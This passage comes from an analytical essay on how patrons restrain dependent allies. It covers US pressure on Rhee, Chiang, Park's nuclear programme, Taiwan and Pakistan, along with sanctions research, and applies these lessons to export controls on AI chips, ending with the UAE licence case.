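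A stronger objection comes from the part of Izumikawa's own theory that deals with weak states. He treats an alliance as an exchange where each side supplies something the other values. Japan could offer industry and a vital location, but South Korea and Taiwan had little to offer. In 1947 the American military chiefs saw little strategic interest in keeping troops or bases in Korea, and in January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson publicly left both South Korea and Taiwan outside the American defence line. A state that badly needs a patron but has little to offer may use threats instead, because success would greatly improve its position and failure would make it only slightly worse. Izumikawa calls this "coercive binding".

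Rhee in 1953 fits that description closely, which suggests that he may have made himself dangerous partly to get a treaty. If so, his later good behaviour was what he gave the United States in return. In Cha's account, the client is already reckless and the treaty restrains him. Izumikawa's argument implies that the hope of a treaty can make a client more reckless. Both can be true of one man at different times, and the documents for May to July 1953 support both. They fit Izumikawa better on how the treaty came about, and Cha better on how the Americans used it during the following year.

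In his review of *Powerplay*, Sempa also questions how coherent the strategy was, arguing that statesmen usually react piecemeal to emergencies. Eisenhower rejected a treaty and then offered one in the same week, which supports this view. *Doubling Down on Asia*, a review from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, summarises Cha's book as describing an informal empire that "could easily coerce" its difficult allies. Coercion would hardly have seemed easy to officials at the 29 May meeting, and Cha himself claims only that control worked some of the time.

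### The five questions in the 1950s

Neither Taiwan nor South Korea could replace American supplies, because the Soviet Union and China were enemies and no other friendly state could have equipped armies of that size. In the earlier model, L was about as high as it can be for any client. A buyer of American chips has less at stake, so if threats to cut off supply often failed against Chiang and Rhee, they should not work better against such a buyer unless some other condition is more favourable.

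The United States could easily detect large movements but had trouble detecting small preparations. American officers served alongside South Korean units, and the CIA learned what Rhee told his generals. Yet his government organised a mass escape from prison camps nominally under American control without Clark finding out in time. Secrecy mattered because the escape happened so quickly. If a breach had unfolded slowly, a patron that discovered it could still have responded before it was complete.

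The weakest point in both cases was whether the United States would carry out its threats. It planned for years to cut off Rhee's army but never did, because a cut-off in the middle of the front would also have endangered American troops. It could not punish Chiang over Quemoy without weakening Taiwan. It did delay aircraft, refuse to strike words from the Agreed Minute and sell fuel for hwan, and each of these smaller steps got some result. These episodes support the idea that modest penalties restrain better than drastic ones, but they are few, and the demands were modest too.

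Washington did not always want to restrain Chiang. It had helped to arm the guerrillas in Burma, and in February 1953 Eisenhower announced that the American navy would no longer shield the Chinese mainland from Chiang's attacks. Eisenhower wanted China to fear an invasion, though he did not want one to happen. Washington was more consistent in trying to restrain Rhee, because an armistice was the administration's main goal in Asia and Rhee was obstructing it.

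Both clients strongly wanted to act. Clark thought Rhee was driven by his age, his "strong feeling that time is running out," and a conviction that what he did in the next few months would decide Korea's future. No plausible loss of aid was likely to outweigh these motives by itself. The treaty helped because it gave Rhee a reason to think South Korea would survive a truce he considered a betrayal, which made it easier for him to leave the north alone.

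## Nuclear and missile supply from the 1970s

The aid that restrained Chiang and Rhee was mostly military, and its purpose was obvious. By the 1970s the United States was selling Taiwan and South Korea nuclear reactors, which are more like AI chips because they have both civilian and military uses. Reactors generate electricity, but their used fuel contains plutonium. A chemical process called reprocessing separates out the plutonium, which a country can then use as fuel in another reactor or make into a weapon. Enrichment, the other route to a bomb, raises the share of the uranium isotope that splits most easily. Most power reactors need only a few per cent, while a weapon usually needs about 90. Washington wanted its allies to generate nuclear power without building weapons, so it had to control how they used the technology after the sale.

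### What a nuclear buyer agrees to

American firms can export reactors and reactor fuel only to countries that have a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. Since 1978, American law has required each new agreement with a country without nuclear weapons to include several conditions. The buyer must open all its nuclear work to inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), including work that uses nothing American. It must get American consent before it reprocesses or enriches material covered by the agreement, or passes it to a third country. If the buyer tests a nuclear device or ends its inspection agreement, the United States can demand the return of what it supplied.

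The consent right also covers plutonium produced in an American-supplied reactor. The United States can therefore veto what the buyer does with that plutonium years later, even in the buyer's own facilities.

The agreement South Korea signed in 1974 was less clear. In a 1975 cable, State Department officials wrote that a pending fuel licence had led people in Congress to ask what control the agreement gave the United States over reprocessing. The department decided that it gave a veto, and Seoul accepted this reading within weeks, according to *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, a collection of declassified documents (Burr, 2017).

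American control over South Korea's nuclear programme has loosened since the 1970s. Park Robyug (2025), in *Expanding US-ROK Nuclear Cooperation*, describes the terms of the 1974 agreement as unilateral. The agreement that replaced it in 2015 recognises Korean research on pyroprocessing, a newer form of reprocessing, and allows South Korea to send spent fuel abroad to be reprocessed. Some American officials and legislators have wanted a stricter "Gold Standard", under which the buyer gives up enrichment and reprocessing. But the United States has "hardly been 'steadfast'" in stopping the spread of fuel-making, according to a summary of Cleary (2012), *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*.

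### Seoul's French plant

President Park Chung-hee started to doubt American protection when the Nixon administration withdrew 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. In December 1974 he authorised work on the design of a nuclear weapon, under the code name Project 890. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) takes this date from a secret 1978 CIA study. Park's government was also negotiating to buy a small reprocessing plant from France.

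Korean officials called the plant a training facility. Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, told their ambassador that it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, enough for about three bombs. The ambassador conceded that this was "devastating".

Even so, American officials disagreed about what President Park intended. The State Department's science bureau thought he might not have firmly decided to build a weapon. It also questioned how far Washington could press South Korea over a plant with a plausible peaceful use, since the country had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and so promised not to build nuclear weapons. But when a Korean official offered to open the plant to American inspectors, the bureau's acting head, Myron Kratzer, replied that inspections were not the main issue. The United States objected to having a "plutonium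 facility physically present" in South Korea, according to Burr. That objection did not require Washington to prove what Park intended.

The first US threat was to an Export-Import Bank loan that South Korea was counting on for its second power reactor, Kori-2. In September 1975 the American ambassador, Richard Sneider, told the acting foreign minister that Seoul was "now jeopardizing" the loan. Seoul refused to cancel the reprocessing plant then and again in October. When Korean officials asked why Japan could buy a much larger French plant, Sneider answered that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the fortified border with North Korea.

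In November Kissinger's advisers Habib and Lord (1975), in *Korean Reprocessing*, recommended warning Seoul that going ahead with the plant would cost it $249 million in reactor credits and could seriously damage future nuclear cooperation. They ruled out breaking existing fuel contracts or threatening the security relationship. They saw "an element of bluff" in Seoul's position and thought that Seoul expected Washington to back down. The reactor loan was a good choice of threat because Seoul could not assume that a friendly president would save it. Key congressional committees had already warned that they were unlikely to approve the loan unless Seoul cancelled the plant.

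The threat also depended on other sellers. Habib and Lord noted that the United States had less leverage the more South Korea could buy elsewhere, and French and Korean officials were already discussing reactor sales. But France said it would accept cancellation if Seoul reimbursed its company's costs. Canada told Seoul that it could not sell its own reactors unless South Korea gave up the plant, according to The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023). By December Seoul was asking for "concrete information" about the nuclear help it would get for cancelling. It ended the French negotiations in January 1976. Kissinger later agreed with Canada's foreign minister that the allies had delivered a "knockout blow", according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

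South Korea's Project 890 continued after the reprocessing plant was stopped. Two White House aides, Lodal and Elliott, had warned in *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing* in 1975 that stopping the plant would not address South Korea's reasons for wanting a bomb. The United States increased its pressure during 1976. According to Hayes and Moon, the American military delivered a threat to cut off support for South Korea's nuclear power programme, and American officials told President Park's cabinet and staff that the project endangered the alliance. Park suspended the project that December.

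Threats were only one of his reasons. The CIA's analysts also pointed to the weapons team's poor performance and the lack of any immediate need for a bomb. Hayes and Moon give most weight to reassurance, including the huge American show of force after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers at the border in August 1976. The cancellation of the French plant is clearer evidence that leverage worked. Seoul had refused repeated requests to cancel it, but gave in when its alternative suppliers sided with Washington.

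### What continued after 1976

The missile engineers were back at work by September 1977. Nuclear weapons designers moved to conventional high-explosives research, which would also be useful if the nuclear project resumed. The CIA thought Korean leaders tolerated such work because it kept their options open without committing them to a bomb. General Chun Doo-hwan, who took power in 1980, scrapped what was left of the weapons programmes in 1981 to win the Reagan administration's support.

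Some of South Korea's scientists still went further than the rules allowed. In April and May 1982, a team in Seoul dissolved irradiated uranium to study how to separate the plutonium, and in 2000 another laboratory used lasers to enrich a tiny amount of uranium, in one instance to 77 per cent. South Korea reported neither experiment at the time. The government later said it had not known about them, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004). The irradiated uranium contained about 0.7 grams of plutonium, roughly a ten-thousandth of what a bomb needs. The IAEA's board called the failure to report a serious concern but noted that the quantities were not significant (IAEA 2004).

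In November 1997, fifteen years after the 1982 experiment, inspectors found two particles of irradiated uranium with plutonium in samples from the laboratory. The technique was new, and they treated the result cautiously. South Korea did not acknowledge the experiment when inspectors asked about it in 1999, and explained it only in March 2004, after a second set of samples had confirmed the finding. The physical evidence remained after the records were gone and the equipment had been dismantled, but inspectors found it too late to stop the work.

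### Missiles with a range limit

South Korea's missile programme grew out of American equipment. From 1974 its engineers tried to turn the Nike Hercules, an American anti-aircraft missile, into one that could hit targets deep in North Korea. When they sought American propellant technology, Washington objected, and they had to accept a range of 180 kilometres and a 440-kilogram warhead. They also bought propellant technology from a French company, so their patron's objection did not cut off the supply.

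In 1979 the two governments turned this bargain into missile guidelines. The United States would help with missile technology, and South Korea would limit its ballistic missiles to a range of 180 kilometres and a warhead of 500 kilograms. The guidelines were a political commitment rather than a treaty. As North Korea built longer-range missiles and then nuclear weapons, successive South Korean governments pressed for looser terms.

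| Year | What South Korea could build |
|---|---|
| 1979 | Ballistic missiles of up to 180 km with a 500 kg warhead |
| 2001 | Up to 300 km with a 500 kg warhead |
| 2012 | Up to 800 km with a 500 kg warhead, or heavier warheads at shorter ranges |
| 2017 | Up to 800 km with no limit on the warhead |
| 2020 | Solid-fuel rockets for launching satellites as well |
| 2021 | No limits under the guidelines |

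A range limit is easier to enforce than a promise to use missiles responsibly. A test flight shows how far a missile goes with one load, and engineers can use its size and fuel to estimate its range with another. A range limit is of little use without a weight limit, because the same missile flies farther with a lighter warhead.

The guidelines lasted 42 years, the first two decades without major change. In May 2021 Presidents Joe Biden and Moon Jae-in agreed to end them. South Korea had become a much more capable arms maker by then, which reduced American leverage. The United States had probably also lost interest in the limit, since it no longer saw longer-range South Korean missiles mainly as a danger to itself.

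### Taiwan's repeated promises

Taiwan had even more reason than South Korea to doubt American protection, because Washington was moving towards diplomatic relations with Beijing. A Taiwanese bomb could have derailed that effort. Canada had sold Taiwan a research reactor of the type that India used to make plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test, and Taiwan ran it at an institute where military officers held senior posts.

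American officials repeatedly obtained promises from Taiwan about reprocessing. In 1973 its foreign minister said that the government had "definitely dropped" the idea of buying a reprocessing plant. In 1976 the United States had evidence of a secret effort to obtain the technology, and that September it demanded that no reprocessing take place on the island. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr 2007) reports that Chiang Ching-kuo, the premier and Chiang Kai-shek's son, gave his personal assurance that there would be none. By January 1977 the institute was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing.

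This time the United States sent a team of nuclear experts. Soon afterwards another visitor, probably an IAEA inspector, told an American official that he had found an unmonitored exit from the pond that held the reactor's used fuel. Someone could have removed fuel without the inspectors knowing, though they had found no sign that anyone had. The Carter administration then told Chiang to suspend the reactor, send his plutonium to the United States, end all work on enrichment and reprocessing, and place every nuclear facility under the cooperation agreement with Washington. Chiang accepted in April 1977, and American teams returned to check.

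In 1978 the Americans still found reason to suspect secret enrichment research at a Taiwanese military institute. Chiang complained that they were treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", and then gave his broadest assurance yet. Meanwhile, the United States had set conditions for restarting the reactor in another bargain.

The military programme resumed in the 1980s. In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun ordered the nuclear institute to become able to produce weapons within three to six months of a decision, the longest the army thought it could hold out against a Chinese attack. This account comes from *Taiwan’s Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, a book summary by the Institute for Science and International Security. Taiwan was also building a secret plant to separate plutonium.

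Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, the institute's deputy director, was a CIA informant. He fled to the United States in January 1988, just before Chiang died. Within a month Washington had pressured Taiwan into ending the programme, according to the BBC's *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis*. Taiwan closed the research reactor and filled the secret plant with concrete, which some 50 trucks delivered. The United States also wanted the used fuel out of the country, and Taiwan later gave up most of it.

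Chang told the BBC that he took no documents and that the Americans already "had all the evidence" and wanted someone to corroborate it. Inspectors could examine fuel, buildings and equipment, but an insider could also explain what the work was for. This mattered in Taiwan because much of the weapons work consisted of computer simulations, which leave no radioactive particles, and tests with ordinary explosives.

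The institute's researchers conclude that Taiwan gave in because it would have lost reactor fuel, important imports and its closest ally in a break with Washington. They emphasise that it did so without resolving its conflict with China or fully trusting American protection. The case is strong evidence that the United States had leverage, but each of its earlier successes had been temporary. It had to keep watching Taiwan for more than a decade, and its final success depended partly on recruiting a senior official of an allied government.

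### Pakistan and the waived sanctions

Pakistan shows what can happen when a patron can see a client's conduct but has a higher priority. Pakistan began its bomb programme in 1972, after losing a war to India, and accelerated it after India's nuclear test. In April 1979 the United States cut off most aid under a law that penalised countries for importing enrichment technology without full international inspections.

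That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The United States needed to send weapons to the Afghan resistance through Pakistan, and Pakistan's ruler, General Zia ul-Haq, knew it. He dismissed an offer of $400 million from the Carter administration as "peanuts". In 1981 the Reagan administration offered $3.2 billion over six years and agreed to sell Pakistan F-16 fighters. Congress allowed the president to waive the sanction.

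The Reagan administration argued that a better-armed Pakistan would feel less need for a bomb. It also set limits but did not enforce them. In 1984 Reagan privately asked Zia to keep enrichment below 5 per cent, but Pakistan exceeded that level and kept its aid. In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which allowed aid to continue only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Reagan and then George H. W. Bush gave that certification until 1989, the year Soviet troops left Afghanistan. In October 1990 Bush declined to certify, and the aid stopped. Pakistan kept its nuclear programme and tested weapons in 1998.

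Burr writes that Washington lacked the power to change the course of Pakistan's programme. That may be right, since Pakistan had help from China and wanted the bomb badly enough to make heavy sacrifices for it. But we can't tell from the 1980s, because the United States never made its large aid package depend on Pakistan stopping enrichment. Pakistan's leverage over Washington lasted as long as the war in Afghanistan, and by 1990 cutting off aid could only punish Pakistan for what it had already achieved.

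Congress made the threat to South Korea more credible by refusing to fund a reactor unless Seoul cancelled the plant, but it let the president waive the penalty on Pakistan.

### When threats to allies work

Nicholas Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) found that American sanctions seldom stopped a nuclear weapons programme already under way. But after Congress made the threat of sanctions credible in the late 1970s, countries that depended heavily on the United States stopped starting new programmes. The countries still sanctioned after that were mostly isolated states with little to lose, so sanctions looked less effective than they were. Miller drew on a statistical study of which countries pursued weapons between 1950 and 2000, a new list of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

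If threats to withhold chips worked the same way, the clients that gave in would leave no public dispute to study. But the absence of a dispute does not prove that a threat worked, since the client may never have wanted to do anything risky. Miller addresses this problem by statistically comparing dependent and less dependent states over time, though he cannot observe the decisions of leaders who never began a weapons program.

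Gene Gerzhoy studied West Germany in detail in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* (2015). He argues that its leaders doubted American guarantees and wanted their own nuclear weapons, and that American threats of military abandonment forced them to give up the idea. In his theory, such threats work only if the ally depends on the patron for its defence and the patron convinces it that protection will continue if it complies. The second condition matches the earlier model's point about clients that expect to lose supply whatever they do.

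Alexander Lanoszka is more sceptical in *Atomic Assurance* (2018), which has long case studies of West Germany, Japan and South Korea and shorter ones of five other allies. He concludes that it is easier to prevent an ally from starting a nuclear weapons programme than to make it stop one, and that American coercion mattered less than other scholars think. Where coercion did help, an ally's economic or technological dependence on the United States was more useful than its military dependence, partly because a threat to abandon an ally also gives it a reason to want nuclear weapons.

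South Korea's case gives some support to both Lanoszka and Gerzhoy. South Korea gave up the French plant because of threats over finance and supply, as Lanoszka would expect, but it suspended Project 890 after warnings about the alliance. The events of 1976 also fit Gerzhoy's second condition, because President Park received strong evidence that American protection would continue. Lanoszka's finding is more relevant to AI, because a chip seller usually controls technology and not the buyer's survival.

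### From reactors to chips

Reactors and chips are both scarce, have civilian and military uses, and come from a small number of suppliers. These similarities have inspired proposals for chip agreements modelled on nuclear ones. But most power reactors need fresh fuel every year or two, so a supplier can eventually shut them down by stopping deliveries, whereas chips keep working after they are delivered. Access to a model on the developer's servers is more like reactor fuel, because the developer has to keep providing it.

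Nuclear controls also rely on a physical step, reprocessing spent fuel, that separates most civilian work from weapons work. A country can run power reactors for decades without reprocessing, so the patron can forbid it without having to judge the country's intentions. Risky AI deployment has no such step, since the same chips can be used for harmless or dangerous work.

| Question | South Korea, 1975–76 | Taiwan, 1976–88 | Pakistan, 1981–89 | A buyer of AI chips |
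|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the client replace the supply? | Hardly, once France and Canada cooperated | No | Not aid on that scale, though China helped with the bomb | It keeps the chips it owns and may find other new ones |
| Can the patron see the conduct? | The purchase clearly, the purpose less so | Only with repeated inspections and informants | Well enough to know its limits had failed | Perhaps where the chips are, seldom what they do |
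| Would it carry out the threat? | Probably, because Congress could block the loan | Probably | Not during the Afghan war | Less likely if it fears losing the market |
| Is restraint what it wants? | Yes | Yes, partly for the sake of relations with China | Less than it wanted Pakistan's help | Often it wants to keep chips from a rival instead |
| How much does the client want to act? | Strongly, but it would bargain | Strongly, with divisions inside the government | Strongly enough to accept a cut-off | Usually less, unless it sees the system as vital to defence |

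The last row is the only one in which a chip supplier is clearly better placed than Washington was in the 1970s. A company that wants to release an AI product early, or a ministry that wants to save money on staff, has much less reason to resist than a government that fears invasion, so a small penalty might change its mind. But the supplier would still have to learn about the deployment, and even nuclear inspectors, who could count fuel and collect particles, sometimes took years to discover what an ally had done.

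## How often patrons succeed across many cases

Historians know so much about Chiang Kai-shek, Rhee, Park and Zia because each quarrelled badly with Washington, so these leaders are a poor sample for estimating how often patrons succeed. Their cases show how pressure works, but researchers have to count successes and failures across many clients, including obscure ones, to estimate its success rate.

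### The cases nobody hears about

*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) uses game theory to explain why the record of imposed sanctions understates how often threats succeed. A government that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has reason to concede before they begin. Most successful threats should therefore end without sanctions, and anyone who studies only imposed sanctions will see mostly failures.

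A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose a patron worries about 100 clients, 30 of which never meant to do anything dangerous. Of the other 70, 20 hold back because they expect a penalty, 20 drop their plans after a private warning, and 30 press on into an open dispute, where 6 give way. A researcher who studies only open disputes finds a success rate of 6 in 30, or 20 per cent. The patron actually restrained 46 of the 70 clients that meant to act, or about 66 per cent. An official defending the policy could claim that 76 of the 100 clients did nothing dangerous, but that figure includes the 30 that the patron never influenced.

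Patrons in open disputes may also have unusual aims. *Friends Against Friends* (Kwoun, 2025) compares the Suez crisis of 1956 with the quarrel over Iraq in 2002 and 2003. It argues that governments sometimes publicly restrain their closest allies, even when the adversary is weak and there is little danger of a wider war, because the crisis has become tied to a separate disagreement inside the alliance. This can happen, for example, when the crisis could set a precedent. If this is right, the best-known cases are partly about something other than the ally's recklessness, so they are a weak guide to cases where a patron only wants its client to be careful.

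### Counting what patrons asked for

John Sislin's 1994 study of American arms transfers is the usual starting point. Sadykova (2016) reports in *Do Arms Have Influence?* that Sislin examined 191 American attempts to influence the policies of arms recipients between 1950 and 1992, and that 58 per cent failed. About 80, or 42 per cent, therefore succeeded.

Such a count includes only attempts that left a record, so it probably misses many private warnings. It also gives every demand the same weight. The United States has used arms sales to seek votes at the United Nations, military bases and peace between Egypt and Israel, according to the Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes most such sales. A government may agree to change a vote much more readily than to give up a war. The Cato Institute also points out that leverage adds nothing when the client already agrees with the patron. The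 count can easily include such cases as successes.

In *Why Allies Rebel*, Barbara Elias (2020) studied nine wars in which a foreign power intervened to help a local government or faction fight insurgents. Local allies fully complied with about a third of the intervening power's requests, partly complied with another third, and refused the rest. For five of the wars, Elias identified 460 specific policy requests in thousands of American, Soviet and Indian government documents. For the other four, she relied on secondary histories and outside observers such as American intelligence agencies.

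Elias worked from the day-to-day paperwork of each alliance, so she could include requests that never became public quarrels. Her sample therefore has less of the bias that Drezner describes, though it still leaves out anything a client did unasked because it knew what the patron wanted. The clients she studied were also unusual, because most were fighting for survival alongside a patron that had already sent its own troops and could not easily leave.

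Elias found that compliance had little effect on who won the war, partly because the patron's advice was not always good. Sri Lanka, one of the stronger local partners, was better able to fight insurgents and to refuse Indian advice.

### Whether aid brings cooperation

Sislin and Elias counted answers to particular requests. Sullivan, Tessman and Li (2011), in *US Military Aid and Recipient State Cooperation*, asked whether governments that receive more American military aid are generally more cooperative towards the United States. They covered 1990 to 2004 and measured cooperation with events data, which are records of what governments do to and with one another. They also controlled for how closely each government's preferences already matched Washington's, because otherwise cooperation that came from shared preferences would look like an effect of aid.

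With limited exceptions, more military aid was associated with significantly less cooperation. The Scholars Strategy Network's *Is Military Aid an Effective Tool for U.S. Foreign Policy?*, a summary of the study for policymakers, adds that recipients cooperated less than governments that received no military aid. Some countries became more cooperative as their aid rose, but formal American allies were less likely to do so.

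One objection is that Washington may give the most aid to the governments it finds hardest to manage. Sullivan and her co-authors found that aid did often rise after a government became less cooperative and fall after it became more cooperative. They therefore jointly estimated how aid and cooperation affected each other, and used another model to account for the United States not choosing recipients at random. These methods reduce the problem, but they rest on assumptions that are hard to check.

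They explain the pattern as reverse leverage. The United States needed the recipients' bases, intelligence or oil and could not easily find another partner in the same place, whereas a recipient might find another source of arms. An alternative theory, which they call the "lonely superpower", is that governments defy a patron to avoid looking like its puppets.

The more useful finding for a patron is that recipients who defied their patrons did not lose aid, so p in the earlier model was close to zero. The study therefore shows what generous supply achieves when clients have little reason to fear losing it. It is much weaker evidence about threats that a patron would carry out.

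However, attaching conditions to aid may not be enough. *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions*, a 2026 article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, notes that even conditional military aid is associated with less security cooperation from recipients, but argues that this failure is only apparent. It explains the pattern by treating counterterrorism aid as a kind of insurance. *US Foreign Aid, Interstate Rivalry, And Incentives For Counterterrorism Cooperation* explains mixed results differently, arguing that paying a government to fight terrorists can backfire if it has more pressing priorities, such as a rival state. Pakistan, given its rivalry with India, is the most likely example.

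General cooperation is also a poor measure of restraint. Krause (1991), in *Military statecraft power and influence in Soviet and American arms transfer relationships*, criticized scholars for not separating a patron's bargaining power from its structural and hegemonic power, which are broader forms of influence. A patron can often lose arguments with a client and still shape what the client's army can do.

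David Kinsella's 1998 work on arms and conflict is more relevant to the question. According to Sadykova, Kinsella found that arms transfers have two opposite effects. New weapons make a state more prone to conflict, but dependence on a foreign supplier makes it less eager to enter a military dispute, because the supplier could cut off shipments in the middle of one. Sadykova's own thesis measured the technical qualities of American weapons instead of their price, and found the expected link with cooperation for aircraft, especially transport aircraft, but not for every type of weapon. These results are weak evidence because the thesis tested several types of weapon and only one or two showed the link.

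Fang, Johnson and Leeds (2014), in *To Concede or to Resist?*, studied restraint directly, using a game-theoretic model of a challenger that makes a demand, a target that must concede or resist, and the target's ally. As in most theories of deterrence, the ally gives the challenger a reason to ask for less. The target may also concede more readily to protect an alliance it values. Fang et al. conclude that allies are well placed to influence both sides in ways that often lead to peace.

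In these cases, though, the target is responding to a challenger's threat, and its ally wants it to accept a settlement. Rhee, by contrast, was planning his own attack in 1953. Private advice between allies is also hard to observe, so when a target concedes, researchers may not know whether its ally persuaded it or the challenger frightened it.

### Why threats may work better on friends

Drezner's best-known claim is that economic threats win more concessions from friends than from enemies. *The Sanctions Paradox* (Drezner 1999) begins with two cases from the early 1990s. United Nations sanctions cost Iraq about half its pre-war national product after it invaded Kuwait in 1990, but it still refused to leave. In 1991 the United States delayed $10 billion in loan guarantees for Israel, then refused to grant them until Israel stopped building new settlements in the occupied territories. Israel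 faced much smaller costs and no threat of force, but its government had agreed by August 1992.

Drezner attributes the difference to how many future disputes each side expects. A government that gives way loses the thing in dispute, and may also lose bargaining power in later disputes because the other side has gained resources or learned that threats work. An enemy expects many more disputes, so it will endure a great deal to avoid losing bargaining power. An ally expects fewer, so it gives more weight to the immediate costs.

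This adds one term to the earlier model. Let F be what the client expects to lose in later disputes by giving way now. It holds back if

p × L > B + F.

With the original numbers, p = 0.3, L = 10 and B = 2, the expected loss from acting is 3. Both a friend and an enemy face this same penalty, but a friend with F = 0.5 holds back because 3 is more than 2.5, while an enemy with F = 2 goes ahead because 3 is less than 4.

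Drezner predicts that the expectation of conflict also affects the patron. It will be eager to put pressure on an enemy, even if this does the patron some harm, but reluctant to threaten a friend unless a cut-off would hurt the friend much more than the patron.

| Gap between the client's costs and the patron's | Few future conflicts expected | Many future conflicts expected |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
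| Small | No threat | Minor concessions |

He tests these predictions on statistics about sanctions and on Russia's dealings with the other fourteen former Soviet republics. He also argues that earlier scholars underrated economic pressure because they focused on publicised disputes, which usually involve enemies.

However, his theory creates its own selection problem. If patrons threaten friends only when the odds of success are already very good, the friends who receive threats are not typical, and a patron that began threatening all its friends would succeed less often. The Israeli example is also more complicated, because the prime minister, Yitzhak Shamir, refused to concede on housing. American pressure contributed to his defeat in the June 1992 election, and his successor, Yitzhak Rabin, accepted the terms.

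A patron can also weaken a friendship by making repeated demands. If even a formally friendly chip buyer expects Washington to make a new demand every year, about trade or its links with China, it has reason to resist a sensible safety request because agreeing might lead to more demands.

### How dependent allies manage to refuse

*The Big Influence of Small Allies*, a 1971 essay by Robert Keohane, describes how small allies could influence the United States in turn. They could bargain with Washington directly, work through American agencies that valued the tie, such as a military service that wanted to keep a base, or work through sympathetic groups in American politics. The loan dispute is an example of the last channel. Drezner notes that President George H. W. Bush angered the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, one of the strongest American foreign policy lobbies, and that Congress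 was reluctant to threaten Israel.

Much weaker states have also won concessions from the United States. *Looking For Leverage* examines how Ethiopia, Zaire and Uganda did so by using intelligence links, bases and joint military interventions.

A review of Elias's book, published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), summarises when local allies cooperated with their patrons. They cooperated more often when an enemy posed an acute threat, or when they shared the patron's interest and the patron did not depend on them to pursue it. If their interests differed, the patron had significant leverage only when it could act without the ally. If it needed the ally to act, as it would with a land reform or a purge of corrupt officers, the ally could refuse or do only half of what was asked.

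Britain and Israel, two of the allies that Pressman studied, fit this reasonably well. In each case, the United States controlled something its ally needed at the time. It failed to stop the attack on Egypt in 1956, but Britain then needed American financial help to defend the pound, and Washington could withhold that help by itself. In the 1991 Gulf War, it also withheld the identification codes that Israeli pilots needed to fly safely among coalition aircraft.

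Dependence on hardware gives a patron less control. Turkey built its air force around American F-16s but still bought Russian S-400 air defence missiles, and the United States expelled it from the F-35 fighter programme for doing so. The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) argues that it is hard to see how Turkey's dependence has shaped its behaviour to American advantage. But the United States had some success in restraining Turkey's use of the missiles. The same paper reports that Turkey refrained from activating the system because it feared more sanctions and the loss of Western aircraft.

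In *The Forgotten Front* (2017), Walter Ladwig compared American support for governments fighting insurgents in the Philippines, South Vietnam and El Salvador. He found that aid with conditions brought more compliance than aid given freely in the hope of goodwill. A client that has already received everything has little reason to make an unpopular change, and it may take generosity as a sign that the patron needs it to survive. Three cases are too few to establish a general success rate, but they show how the same client responded to different approaches over several years.

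Ransom Miller (2026), in *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?*, also reads the research as favouring conditions, but argues that Washington relies mostly on persuasion because its policymakers fear that a client will turn to China, Russia or Iran. The Stimson Center thinks policymakers exaggerate this danger, because changing suppliers requires new training, spare parts and maintenance, and the new patron may get no more obedience than the old one did. It also expects a narrow condition to drive away fewer clients than a broad embargo, since a client that refuses to yield has nothing to lose by switching patrons once it is under an embargo.

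### A rough base rate

Sislin and Elias together suggest that a client that depends on the patron's weapons or troops fully complies with a specific demand between a third and two-fifths of the time. Counting partial compliance raises Elias's figure to about two-thirds. The patron's true effect could be higher, because some clients comply before anyone records a demand. It could also be lower, because some clients would have complied anyway and because patrons tend to avoid asking for what they expect a client to refuse.

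The figure does not apply to every kind of demand. The best study points to no benefit from offering generous aid in return for general cooperation. Demands to keep technology away from a rival may succeed more often than average, since the patron cares strongly about them and the client often loses only a sale. When Washington objected to Israeli arms exports to China, an Israeli official quoted by the Cato Institute said Israel would have "no choice but to comply". Nobody has produced a separate success rate for demands to stop a military operation or to use a weapon more carefully, which are the closest equivalents to stopping a risky deployment.

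None of these studies measures AI conduct. Their clients are governments and armed factions, not companies, and their outcomes are votes, reforms, disputes and wars. A success rate of one third is therefore only a starting point, to be adjusted using the five questions. Elias's work gives one reason to raise it for a model on the developer's own servers, where the supplier can block a use without the client's help. It also gives a reason to lower it when a patron asks a ministry to test software that runs on chips the ministry already owns, because the ministry has to do the testing itself and may do only part of it.

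## The United Arab Emirates and American AI chips

From late 2023 the United States required sellers to get a licence before shipping advanced AI chips to anyone in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In July 2026 it dropped that requirement for the Emirati government and a short list of companies. Between those dates the UAE's leading AI company broke with its Chinese suppliers, so the case helps test whether clients give way more readily when the patron mainly wants to keep technology from a rival.

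G42 is an Abu Dhabi company. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE president's brother and the country's national security adviser, so pressuring G42 is close to pressuring the state.

### The 2023 licence and the break with China

The licence requirement concerned China's access to chips, not how Emiratis used AI. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) published chip rules, effective that November, with the stated aim of "further restricting China's ability to obtain critical technologies" for its armed forces. The rules extended licensing to groups of countries through which chips might reach China. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that the rules covered the UAE because it was in Country Group D:4, an existing list of countries that raise concerns about missile technology.

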